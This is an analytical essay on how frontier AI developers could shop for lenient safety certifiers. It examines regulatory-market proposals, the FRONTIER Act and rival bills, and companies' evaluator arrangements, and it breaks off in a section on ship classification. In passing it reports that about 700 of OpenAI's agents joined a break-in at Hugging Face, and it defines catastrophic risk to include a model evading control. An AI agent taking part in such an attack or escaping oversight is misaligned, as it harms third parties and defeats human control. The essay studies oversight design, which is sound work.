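# Preventing AI developers from shopping for lenient safety certifiers

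## How a developer could shop for an easy safety verdict

In certification, an outside body checks a firm, product or system and vouches for it to people who cannot easily check it themselves. Private organisations certify ships, medical devices and company accounts, usually for a fee from the firm they are checking. Many proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would extend certification to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The certifier might be an accounting firm, a nonprofit laboratory or a new kind of licensed company, and the law might call it an auditor, assessor or verifier.

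Certifier shopping means choosing, replacing or threatening to replace a certifier to get an easier verdict. It is possible wherever a firm chooses and pays its own certifier and can switch to another. Ship owners have long had that freedom with the private societies that certify their vessels. AI developers have it too, and it will matter more as governments, insurers and customers begin to attach consequences to the verdict.

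### What a certifier would check, and who would pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of the model or of user data, and wider social harms such as addiction. For each risk, the auditor would verify the company's own claims and compare its conduct with its published safety policy, the law and good industry practice. This would require access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the peak of current practice. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do.

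Present assessments are much narrower. They mostly test what a model can do in areas such as biology and hacking, and rarely look at how the company makes decisions. What counts as a pass is also unsettled. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, asked whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and against whose expectations. Even a well-funded tester may not be measuring the right thing, because it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Vague standards make shopping easier because a lenient certifier can pass a developer by interpreting them generously, whereas it would have to lie if they were precise.

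Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. The payment can be in kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI output to investigate the hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI had paid for the credits METR used. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks such arrangements. Self-review is at the bottom, followed by review by a second team inside the same company, and then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is where most outside audits of algorithms now fall. At the top is an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, and who has an enforceable right of access.

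A rule that fees must not depend on the verdict helps only a little. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still suspect that its next contract, or its next chance to examine a model, depends on the verdict. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models, and may soften a finding to keep that access.

Outsiders can rarely tell how a developer and its evaluator came to work together. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they described various parts of the process. The category that includes how evaluators were chosen and paid averaged 0.15, the lowest of nine. Seventeen reports scored zero in this category, and the other three were all developers' own papers. The scores measure reporting rather than conduct, so they are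 not evidence that any developer shopped for a lenient evaluator, but readers of those reports could not have noticed if one had.

A favourable verdict could benefit a developer in several ways. In some schemes the law requires developers to hold a contract with a licensed verifier, so the verdict serves as permission. In others it protects the developer from lawsuits when a customer misuses a model. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and they see insurers as a natural source of funding for auditors because insurers need accurate estimates of risk. Business customers may also read a certificate as a sign that a product is safe to adopt. The more a developer stands to lose from a refusal, the stronger its incentive to find a certifier who will approve its system.

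### The licensed verifier and the case for competition

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, did much to shape the idea of licensing private bodies to do this work. They set out an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it at length in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government first decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and can switch. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

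Their worked example concerns red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A government worried about biological weapons would announce a deadline for every frontier developer to hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license companies based on whether their tests warrant high confidence that a model does not help non-state attackers make dangerous toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" means and revise the answer as techniques improve.

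Hadfield and Clark's main reason for wanting several regulators instead of one good one is investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for overseeing it, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that a government agency would ever build such tools. A market would give engineers and investors a reason to try. Rival regulators would also have a motive to expose each other's cheating, and officials could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

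In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the licence is supposed to fix how strict private regulators are, so that they compete only on price and efficiency. That is sound where the government can measure the outcome itself, as it can with car crashes, but it cannot count the biological attacks that a model might one day assist before they happen. For rare and severe harms, the expert group therefore has to judge a certifier's methods instead of its results, and the certifier can save money by being less thorough with little chance that anyone notices soon. Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators may skimp to win business, and they cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases in which governments relied on private checking and failed to supervise it.

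*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the same idea. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A developer that opted in and earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) over harm caused by people who misuse its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. Ball prefers several bodies to a single regulator, arguing in part that a single regulator's rules tend to grow more complex and costly, and that different methods should compete because nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI. Some bodies might specialise, for instance in models that anyone can download.

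Ball's proposal also discourages shopping directly. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified immediately loses legal protection. Suppose companies A and B both use the most lenient body on the market, and B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm. If the commission revokes the body's licence for negligence, A loses its legal protection too. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with lax standards and careless clients.

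The threat of revocation is clever, but Ball calls it a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so a slightly lenient certifier has little to fear. Revocation would also be harder for a commission to carry out if many developers used the same lenient certifier, because more of the industry would lose protection. A developer might reasonably conclude that a popular lenient certifier is a safer choice than an obscure one.

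Campaigners now call such bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs), meaning private bodies licensed by government to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify them by 2028, according to Stan. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the advocacy organisation Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when the 2025 proposal appeared, promises a "race to the top" in which verified companies earn a "gold standard" seal and win customers from less careful rivals. This requires customers to be able to tell a demanding verifier from an easy one. If every IVO's seal looks the same, a developer gets the same commercial benefit from the easiest verifier.

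### Four ways to shop

The simplest way to shop for a verdict is to pick a lenient certifier at the start. The developer asks around, learns who tests lightly or accepts a narrow scope, and signs with them. Outsiders have nothing to spot, because nobody has been dismissed and no bad report exists. Weak rules on who can act as a certifier make this easy. In September 2026 several large AI companies agreed with the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and has a commercial interest in keeping cheaper rivals out, but the effect on honest firms is real. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a working auditor, argues that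 auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who do not. Without it, some will lower their standards and others will leave.

A developer can also switch certifiers after a bad finding. The first certifier reports a serious flaw, the developer disputes it, and the contract ends. The new certifier starts without the first one's records and may never hear of the flaw. This form of shopping leaves a trace, since somebody could publish the change of certifier, but the developer can easily disguise the reason for it.

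A developer does not need a lenient certifier if it can consult several and show only a favorable opinion. Suppose each certifier works honestly but has a 30% chance of missing what is wrong with a doubtful system, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that consults one has a 30% chance of a pass. If it quietly consults three, its chance of at least one pass is 66%, and with five it is 83%. These numbers are invented, and real certifiers who use similar tests would tend to miss the same things, which would lower the gain. The developer deceives by hiding the refusals. Current practice would allow this concealment. Brundage and colleagues note that confidential contracts govern most assessments and that developers sometimes do not disclose who the evaluators were.

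Finally, a developer can stay with its current evaluator and win concessions by threatening to leave, even if the threat is unspoken. An evaluator who knows that next year's contract is open may agree to drop a topic from the scope or move a finding to an appendix. Desai describes this pressure, including a developer who disputes a vulnerability and pushes to narrow the scope. A narrow scope can make an audit useless even if everything in the report is true. New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools shows this effect, although there the law itself set the narrow scope. According to Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the audits it required appear to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour. This form of shopping is the hardest to police because the developer never changes certifier and the only record is a report that is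 slightly milder than it should have been.

Developers also change certifiers for good reasons. Another firm may charge less for the same work or finish it on time. The old one may lack a skill the developer now needs, which is likely because evaluators specialize. Brundage and colleagues describe Apollo Research as concentrating on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks. A developer might also worry that an evaluator who works for its competitors will reveal its secrets. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy for such reasons, since a certifier that cannot lose a client has little reason to improve. A ban on switching would protect slow and incompetent certifiers along with strict ones, so the remedies have to make switching for a softer verdict unprofitable without discouraging switches for other reasons.

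### A simple model of the certifier's choice

Shopping succeeds only if some certifier is willing to pass a system it doubts. A small model, purely illustrative, shows when that would pay. Let *p* be the extra chance of losing the client if the certifier refuses, and *V* the value of keeping the client. Let *q* be the chance that a wrongful pass comes to light, and *C* what the exposure would cost the certifier. A certifier who cares only about money passes the doubtful system when

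*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

Suppose a certifier makes $2 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for three more years, so *V* is $6 million. It thinks refusing to pass the developer's system carries a 40% chance of losing the client. If it passes the system, it sees a 5% chance that the flaw will emerge and people will trace it to the certificate, which would cost the certifier $30 million in damages and lost business. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.4 × $6 million, or $2.4 million. Passing has an expected cost of 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million, so the certifier passes the system. It would refuse if the chance of exposure rose above 8%, or if the chance of losing the client fell below 25%.

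Real certifiers have professional pride, and some would refuse to give an easy verdict at any price. But a developer that is free to choose its certifier needs to find only one that would agree.

Five remedies recur in other industries. Each works mainly on one term of the inequality, and disclosure and assignment both work on *p*.

| Remedy | Term it changes | Illustrative change | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of passing | Certifier's choice |
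|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $2.4m | $1.5m | Pass |
| Disclosure and handover | *p* | 40% to 20% | $1.2m | $1.5m | Refuse |
| Rotation, one year left | *V* | $6m to $2m | $0.8m | $1.5m | Refuse |
| Assignment | *p* | 40% to 2% | $0.12m | $1.5m | Refuse |
| Back-checks | *q* | 5% to 14.5% | $2.4m | $4.35m | Refuse |
| Liability | *C* | $30m to $60m | $2.4m | $3.0m | Refuse |

The numbers in the table were chosen so that every remedy works. A disclosure rule that lowered *p* only to 30% would leave the cost of refusing at $1.8 million, and the certifier would still pass the system. Evidence is needed to determine how far each remedy moves its term in practice.

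A disclosure rule requires a developer that changes certifier to say so and explain why. A handover rule requires the old certifier to pass its unresolved findings to the new one. Together they make leaving less useful to the developer, and so weaken its threat to leave, because the new certifier will know about the flaws the old one found. Neither rule affects a developer that chose a lenient certifier from the start. To stop a developer from collecting opinions and hiding most of them, the disclosure rule would have to cover every certifier it consulted, not only the one it dismissed.

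Mandatory rotation is a legal limit on how long one certifier may serve the same client. It shrinks *V*, since a certifier that must leave next year has only one year of profit to protect. It may also raise *q*, because a successor will soon examine the same systems. The effect is weakest early in the term. In the example, a certifier with three or more permitted years left has just as much to lose as it would without rotation. Rotation also makes the developer choose a new certifier every few years, which gives it more chances to pick a lenient one.

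Under assignment, a regulator or a lottery chooses the developer's certifier. This comes closest to removing *p*, and it is the only one of the five that takes away the developer's initial choice. The table sets *p* at 2% rather than zero because a developer may still complain to the regulator about a certifier it dislikes, or may have other work to offer the certifier. Assignment also doesn't settle who pays. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy, but they find too little evidence to recommend one.

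A back-check is a second, independent inspection made to test the certifier who did the first. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version for AI in which a separate auditor, with equal access, repeats an audit. If a regulator back-checks one pass in five and the second inspector catches half of the wrongful ones, the chance of exposure through a back-check is 10%, and the overall chance rises from 5% to 14.5%. The table assumes that exposure costs the full $30 million however it happens, which may be too optimistic. A back-check usually reveals the flaw before anybody is hurt. If the only result is a $5 million penalty, back-checks add about $0.5 million to the expected cost of passing, bringing it to roughly $2 million. That is still less than the $2.4 million cost of refusing, so back-checks without a larger penalty would not change this certifier's decision.

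Liability, the duty to pay for harm that a wrongful certificate helped to cause, raises *C*, but only up to the certifier's own wealth. A firm with $30 million cannot lose $60 million, and most AI evaluators are small beside the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues also worry about too much liability, since auditors who face damages out of proportion to their fees may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

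In terms of the same inequality, Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy, which raises *p*, and rely on the licensing agency to raise *q* and *C* by more. How the agency rewards certifiers therefore matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this question in *Both eyes open* using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy the more successful ones. They found that rewarding private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour leaves them little reason to invest in better methods, because AI companies are likely to learn how hard the regulators are looking and adjust their conduct to match. They recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The lost payment adds to *C*, but it deters only if the government has its own way to discover the misses.

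## What American AI bills and company agreements say about choosing an auditor

In July 2026 six members of Congress proposed licensed verifiers in a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader plan called the Great American AI Act, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is a Republican, and his co-author, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat. LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three sponsors from each party and shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for compulsory outside reviews.

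By early December, Congress had not passed the bill, Trahan had revised it, and two rival bills had appeared. The July text is still worth examining because it details how a developer would hire a verifier and what would happen to the verifier's findings.

### Two outside checks with different rules

The FRONTIER Act would put two outside checks on the largest companies. Both concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

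| | Annual compliance audit | Ongoing IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Question | Did the company follow its own published safety framework? | Do the framework and the company's practice reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
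| Who may do it | Any competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | An IVO with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but not on condition of a result | Left to regulations |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the government within 30 days | The government and the developer at the same time |
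| Minimum frequency | Once a year | Once every six months |

A company large enough to need an IVO must have the compliance audit too.

Of the two audits, the compliance audit is much easier to shop for. Its auditor needs no licence, and the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report. Suppose a developer hears in the tenth month that its auditor has found serious departures from the framework. It could end the contract before the report arrives, hire another firm and publish only the second firm's report. The damage would probably be limited, because whether a company followed its own written rules is a fairly factual question, and a second competent auditor would often find the same departures. But the Act lets developers restrict an auditor's note-taking and forbid it to copy, keep or remove materials, so a dismissed auditor may have almost nothing to pass on to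 the second.

The IVO has the harder question and the more valuable opinion, and the Act guards it better.

### How a developer would choose its IVO

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act requires each very large developer to "retain" a licensed IVO. The developer chooses the IVO, and the section doesn't limit how often it may switch. The duty begins a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. There might be only one IVO at first, so developers couldn't shop around, but they would have more opportunity to do so as other IVOs entered the market.

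A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would prescribe fixes, how it would keep up with changes in the technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown that it was independent of the AI industry. Regulations would also set minimum requirements for assessments. These rules are meant to keep very lenient IVOs out of the market, so that no developer can start with one.

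Above that minimum, IVOs could still differ a great deal, because each proposes its own methods and the standard they apply is loose. They have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Act defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, calculates an expected harm of $10 billion and accepts the model, while the other puts the chance at 3%, calculates $30 billion and objects. Both may be honest, and neither can prove the other wrong. A developer that knows which IVO tends to give lower estimates can hire that one.

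The independence requirement is hard to apply because an IVO must be independent of the AI industry, yet its fees will come from AI companies unless somebody else pays. Unlike the rules for compliance auditors, Section 5 does not ban payment by result. It relies on conflict-of-interest regulations and requires IVOs to report their sources of funding. The Under Secretary could use those regulations to cap the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client, or could rely on disclosure alone.

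A smaller provision lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, as long as it remains responsible for the whole. A developer whose IVO knows little about biological weapons can therefore ask it to bring in someone who does. This helps to separate good reasons for changing IVO from bad ones, because a missing skill becomes a less convincing excuse for switching.

### What happens to a bad finding

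The FRONTIER Act's strongest protection against shopping is that the IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A developer that dislikes the report can still dismiss the IVO, but the government will already have the findings.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it will respond to the recommended fixes. After that, the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and must publish the full report. It may redact trade secrets, security details, personal information and material that would endanger the public, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Federal and state law officers can challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary must rule within 30 days.

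The Act also makes it harder for a developer to negotiate less thorough work from its existing IVO. The IVO decides how often to report, subject to the six-month minimum. Its report must describe any material limit on scope or access, and a senior person must sign a certification that the report omits nothing important. A developer could still press for a milder description of a flaw, but getting the flaw left out would be harder because the signatory would have to make a false statement to the government.

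The weak point is the period before an IVO files a report, when dismissing it could delay reporting. Suppose an IVO files a report on 1 January and the developer dismisses it on 1 June, a month before the next one is due. The wording seems to allow the six-month limit to start again for the successor. If it does, the government might receive nothing more until 1 December, eleven months after the first report.

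Two other duties partly close this gap. An IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days of determining that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, and must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither duty applies while the IVO is still investigating a suspicion, so a developer that acts early enough can end the investigation before the IVO has to report.

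The successor has a right to the records reasonably necessary for its work, and the developer must keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years. A careful successor would ask for its predecessor's reports, but Sections 3 to 7 don't require it to. They also don't require the old IVO to speak to the new one or explain why it left.

Those sections do not limit how long an IVO may serve a client, set a procedure for assigning IVOs, or require anyone to announce a change of IVO. Officials could notice a change afterward by comparing the developer's 30-day submissions, which must name the IVO and the person who led the assessment. The developer would not have to disclose in either submission who ended the relationship or how many other IVOs it approached first.

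### Repeat assessments, revocation and immunity

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary a version of the back-check. The Under Secretary may at any time order a developer to obtain an extra assessment, or order "a licensed IVO" to produce one, to reproduce or validate earlier findings. A developer that obtains the assessment itself might return to the IVO whose work is in doubt or choose another friendly one. The second option looks more useful because "a licensed IVO" could include one that the developer did not hire. If so, the Under Secretary could pick the second inspector, which would add a little assignment to a scheme in which developers otherwise choose their own IVOs. The Act sets no minimum number of these checks, so an IVO could go for years without one.

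The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding, among other things, that the IVO's plan was misleading, that it departed materially from the plan, that it lost its independence or that its methods are obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified fails to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it reported the problem, that it recommended an adequate fix and that the developer failed to carry out the fix.

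This rule is stricter than Ball's proposal, in which a certifier loses its licence for negligence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could also lose its licence if it did careful work but missed a flaw. Its best protection is to have reported the flaw, so it has good reason to list every deficiency it can think of. That would discourage leniency, but it would also lead to long reports in which serious warnings are mixed with trivial ones.

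However, the Act gives IVOs very broad immunity from lawsuits. If a catastrophic risk materialises, nobody can sue the IVO for property damage. People who suffer serious physical injury, and the representatives of those injured or killed, can sue only for wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules has not committed wilful misconduct. This immunity goes well beyond the limited protection that Brundage and colleagues favour, since a merely careless IVO would pay victims nothing.

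The licence therefore has to do nearly all the work of deterrence. To adapt the earlier model of the certifier's choice, leave out damages and suppose that an IVO has *n* clients, each worth *V*, and loses them all if it loses its licence. With *p* still the extra chance that a refusal loses the client, and *q* the chance of exposure, the IVO passes a doubtful system when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *n* × *V*

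which simplifies to

*p* / *n* > *q*

With the earlier figure of 40% for *p*, an IVO with four clients refuses only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. An IVO with one client refuses only if it is above 40%, because losing its licence is no worse for it than losing its only client. Regular repeat assessments could make exposure more likely. In the earlier example, checking one pass in five raised the chance to 14.5%, enough to deter an IVO with three or more equal clients but not one with two.

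IVOs would have few possible clients. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which comments on a different federal proposal, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If five developers each hired a different IVO, every IVO would have one large client and little other business to lose. The Act requires an annual report to Congress on barriers to a "competitive and robust" market, but competition in such a small market would weaken the threat of revocation. An IVO with a valuable business outside frontier AI would be easier to deter if scandal in one line of work drove away customers in the other.

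Concentration would bring back a weakness of Ball's scheme, because a certifier's licence becomes harder to revoke as more developers use that certifier. Sections 3 to 7 provide no transition period for clients of an IVO that loses its licence. Revocation is mandatory once the Under Secretary makes the relevant finding, but an official who feared disrupting those clients could delay the finding.

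A developer gains less from an easy verdict under the July text than under Ball's scheme, because the text's verification rules don't protect it from lawsuits. A bad report brings publicity, pressure to make changes and, in the worst case, an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce to stop using a model. A developer that ignores an ordinary recommendation must explain why, though regulations could make some fixes compulsory. Developers therefore still have reasons to want a friendly IVO, but weaker ones than if they needed the IVO's approval to release a model.

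### What regulators and states could add

The Under Secretary could fix some of these omissions without a new law. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's 30-day submission to include any extra information that regulations specify, so a regulation could make developers say whether they had changed IVO, why, and which others they had consulted. The power to write conflict-of-interest rules might also allow a limit on how many years an IVO can work for one client. Having a regulator assign IVOs would be harder, because the Act makes the developer responsible for retaining one, and a developer could argue in court that the regulator had no authority to choose for it.

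Under the July version, states could not have filled the gaps themselves. Section 9 would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party auditing and independent verification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A state that wanted developers to announce a change of verifier would have had to persuade Congress or the Commerce Department.

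That has changed, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which reports that neither Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. The revised version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. If the revision passed, a state could try notice or rotation rules, and other states could see whether they worked. But an IVO might then face several sets of rules about the same client.

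### Government evaluators and other rivals

The SAFE AI Act would remove the developer's choice of auditor. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

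A developer could not dismiss such an evaluator and hire a more lenient one, so *p* in the model would fall close to zero, though the developer might still lobby for a softer standard. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in its review that, with so few labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry that has to be built from nothing.

The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require CAISI, a government centre that evaluates AI, to test systems before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer could therefore avoid a strict evaluation if CAISI had too few staff to finish on time. Delay is also a concern with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the present pace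 of AI development.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act falls between the other two. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on IVOs, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A lenient verdict would be worth far more to a developer under this bill, because a refusal could delay a product on which it has spent billions. If developers chose their own IVOs, as they would under the July FRONTIER text, they would be most tempted to shop for a lenient one under the bill where a wrong verdict mattered most. The case for letting developers choose their IVO weakens as its verdict comes closer to deciding whether they can release a model.

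Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's description of the leaked text. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them, so long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

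The FRONTIER Act starts the 72 hours when the IVO determines that the risk exists, but the leaked draft, as Politico described it, starts them when the assessment ends. Under the draft, a developer shopping for a lenient auditor might therefore prevent the report by cancelling an assessment before it is complete. The draft drew heavy criticism, mostly on other grounds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft.

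Campaigners for stricter rules have focused on whether audits happen at all. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also asked for the government rather than companies to set safety standards, but made no request about who should select the auditor. A developer could meet both audit requirements, as many people understand them, by hiring a separate firm of its choice every year and replacing it whenever it liked.

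### The auditors companies are already choosing

AI companies are now choosing outside assessors without any of these laws in force. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's AI task force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The December Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

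The order of the deadlines favours the companies. According to Reuters, minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Each company therefore has to choose its auditor before the standards that auditor might apply are settled. The accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor, an omission Desai criticised, so it doesn't limit whom the companies can choose.

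Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much more demanding. In October 2026 the company announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Their access is comparable, but a bank does not choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

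The right to publish offers some protection against a quiet dismissal. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after an awkward finding, METR could presumably say so, and the company would have to explain itself. But an evaluator that hoped to return, or to work for another developer, might choose to stay silent. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so they could do less to protest. Evaluators can also see from this difference that their access and publication rights may depend on the company's trust.

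OpenAI chose four assessors and announced its agreements with them in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for studying AI systems), and Goodfire (which examines the inner workings of models). Each assessor agrees on the scope of its work with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

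The right to publish makes it difficult for OpenAI to show only the most favourable opinion, because any of the four assessors could release a critical report even if the other three were satisfied. The agreed scopes are a bigger concern, because if each assessor examines a different subject, none of them checks another's work, and a topic that OpenAI would rather avoid might fall outside every scope. Delays matter most around a launch, since a warning published two months after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

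METR appears in both arrangements. This might strengthen its position, since it could lose one client and still have the other. It also shows how few organisations the leading developers consider qualified to do this work. A developer that wanted to replace a strict assessor with an equally respected but more lenient one would have few options. There are more assessors who are less respected, and the accord does not exclude them.

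Most assessments are done under confidential contracts, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether a developer has already dropped an evaluator over its findings. An evaluator whose contract isn't renewed may look like one that has finished its project. Neither side has much reason to correct that impression, because doing so could cause a scandal for the developer and give the evaluator a reputation for embarrassing its clients.

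In one visible case, however, a developer chose an assessor that had published unflattering findings about it. In August 2026 METR published its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, which found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. Three months later OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. But the break-in was already public, and dropping the organisation that had investigated it would have looked terrible. A better test would be whether a developer keeps an assessor that finds a serious flaw a few weeks before a launch, when only the two of them know about it.

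## Ship owners who changed classification society

Frontier AI developers have been hiring outside assessors for only a few years, mostly under confidential contracts, but ship owners have been able to change certifiers for generations. Accident investigators, courts and port inspectors have documented in detail what happened to some of their ships. A ship's certifier is a classification society, a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships, surveys the ships and certifies that they comply. Changing societies is called a transfer of class, and critics call it class-hopping when an owner does it to escape a strict society.

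### How a ship gets and keeps its class

Ship classification began as a service to insurers. In 1760, marine underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a committee to assess the ships that owners wanted them to cover, according to *Classification societies*, a guide from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). The insurers bore the loss if a bad ship got a good grade. Today the shipowner chooses and pays the society. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, though IACS members class over 90% of the world's commercial tonnage.

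A classification society checks a new ship's design and construction, then surveys the hull and machinery on a five-year cycle. It does a general examination every year, a closer one about halfway through the cycle, and a "special survey" every fifth year. The special survey can take weeks and usually requires a dry dock, and technicians measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. The surveys get stricter as the ship ages. If a surveyor finds a significant defect, the society can impose a condition of class, which is a repair or further survey that the owner must complete by a set date to keep the certificate.

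The same society usually also works for a government. Every ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and must enforce international safety rules on board. Many flag states lack the staff to inspect ships around the world, so they let societies do it, and the society's survey then also counts as the government's. When a society suspends a ship's class, the flag state generally cancels the related safety certificates, which can stop the ship from trading.

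IACS admits that surveys have limits. A surveyor may board only once in twelve months and examines only a sample of the structure. The society depends on the owner to report damage between surveys. According to IACS, a class certificate is only a statement that the ship complies with the society's rules, not a "warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness".

### Why an owner would move

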